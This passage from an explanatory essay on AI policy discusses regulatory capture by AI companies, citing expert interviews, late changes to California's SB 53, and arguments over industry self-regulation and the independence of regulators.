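Companies can also weaken these rules before they take effect. Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), a study of regulatory capture. The industry's power to set the agenda came up in 15 of the interviews, and its control of information came up in nine. The experts worried mainly that capture would lead to weak rules, no rules, or rules that favour some goals too heavily, though the interviews can't show how often these problems occur.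 David Sacks complained of nearly the opposite, that Anthropic, a leading company, wanted rules to hold back its rivals.

The late changes to SB 53, which also narrowed the definition of an incident, are consistent with concerns about weak rules. But these changes alone are not evidence of regulatory capture, because legislators may have made them to win votes or to avoid overburdening developers.

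There is also a strong case for letting companies help, because they hold most of the relevant information and many of the people who can interpret it have worked for them. A regulator that excluded everyone with ties to the industry might be independent but unable to recognize a misleading test. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that OpenAI's plan depends on threshold definitions and assessor institutions that mostly don't exist yet, and that much of the work of creating them falls to policymakers.

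Karpf asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself at all. Amodei agrees that self-regulation isn't a complete solution, because a single company that defects could endanger the public. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Newsweek that society needs AI expertise that AI companies don't own. Government evaluators could provide some of it, if the government can recruit and keep them.

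A regulator needs AI companies to explain how their models work and to hand over test results, which outsiders can then check. But it doesn't have to rely on them to decide how much risk the public should bear, who evaluates their models or what happens after a bad result. Their interests are most likely to differ from the public's on those questions.
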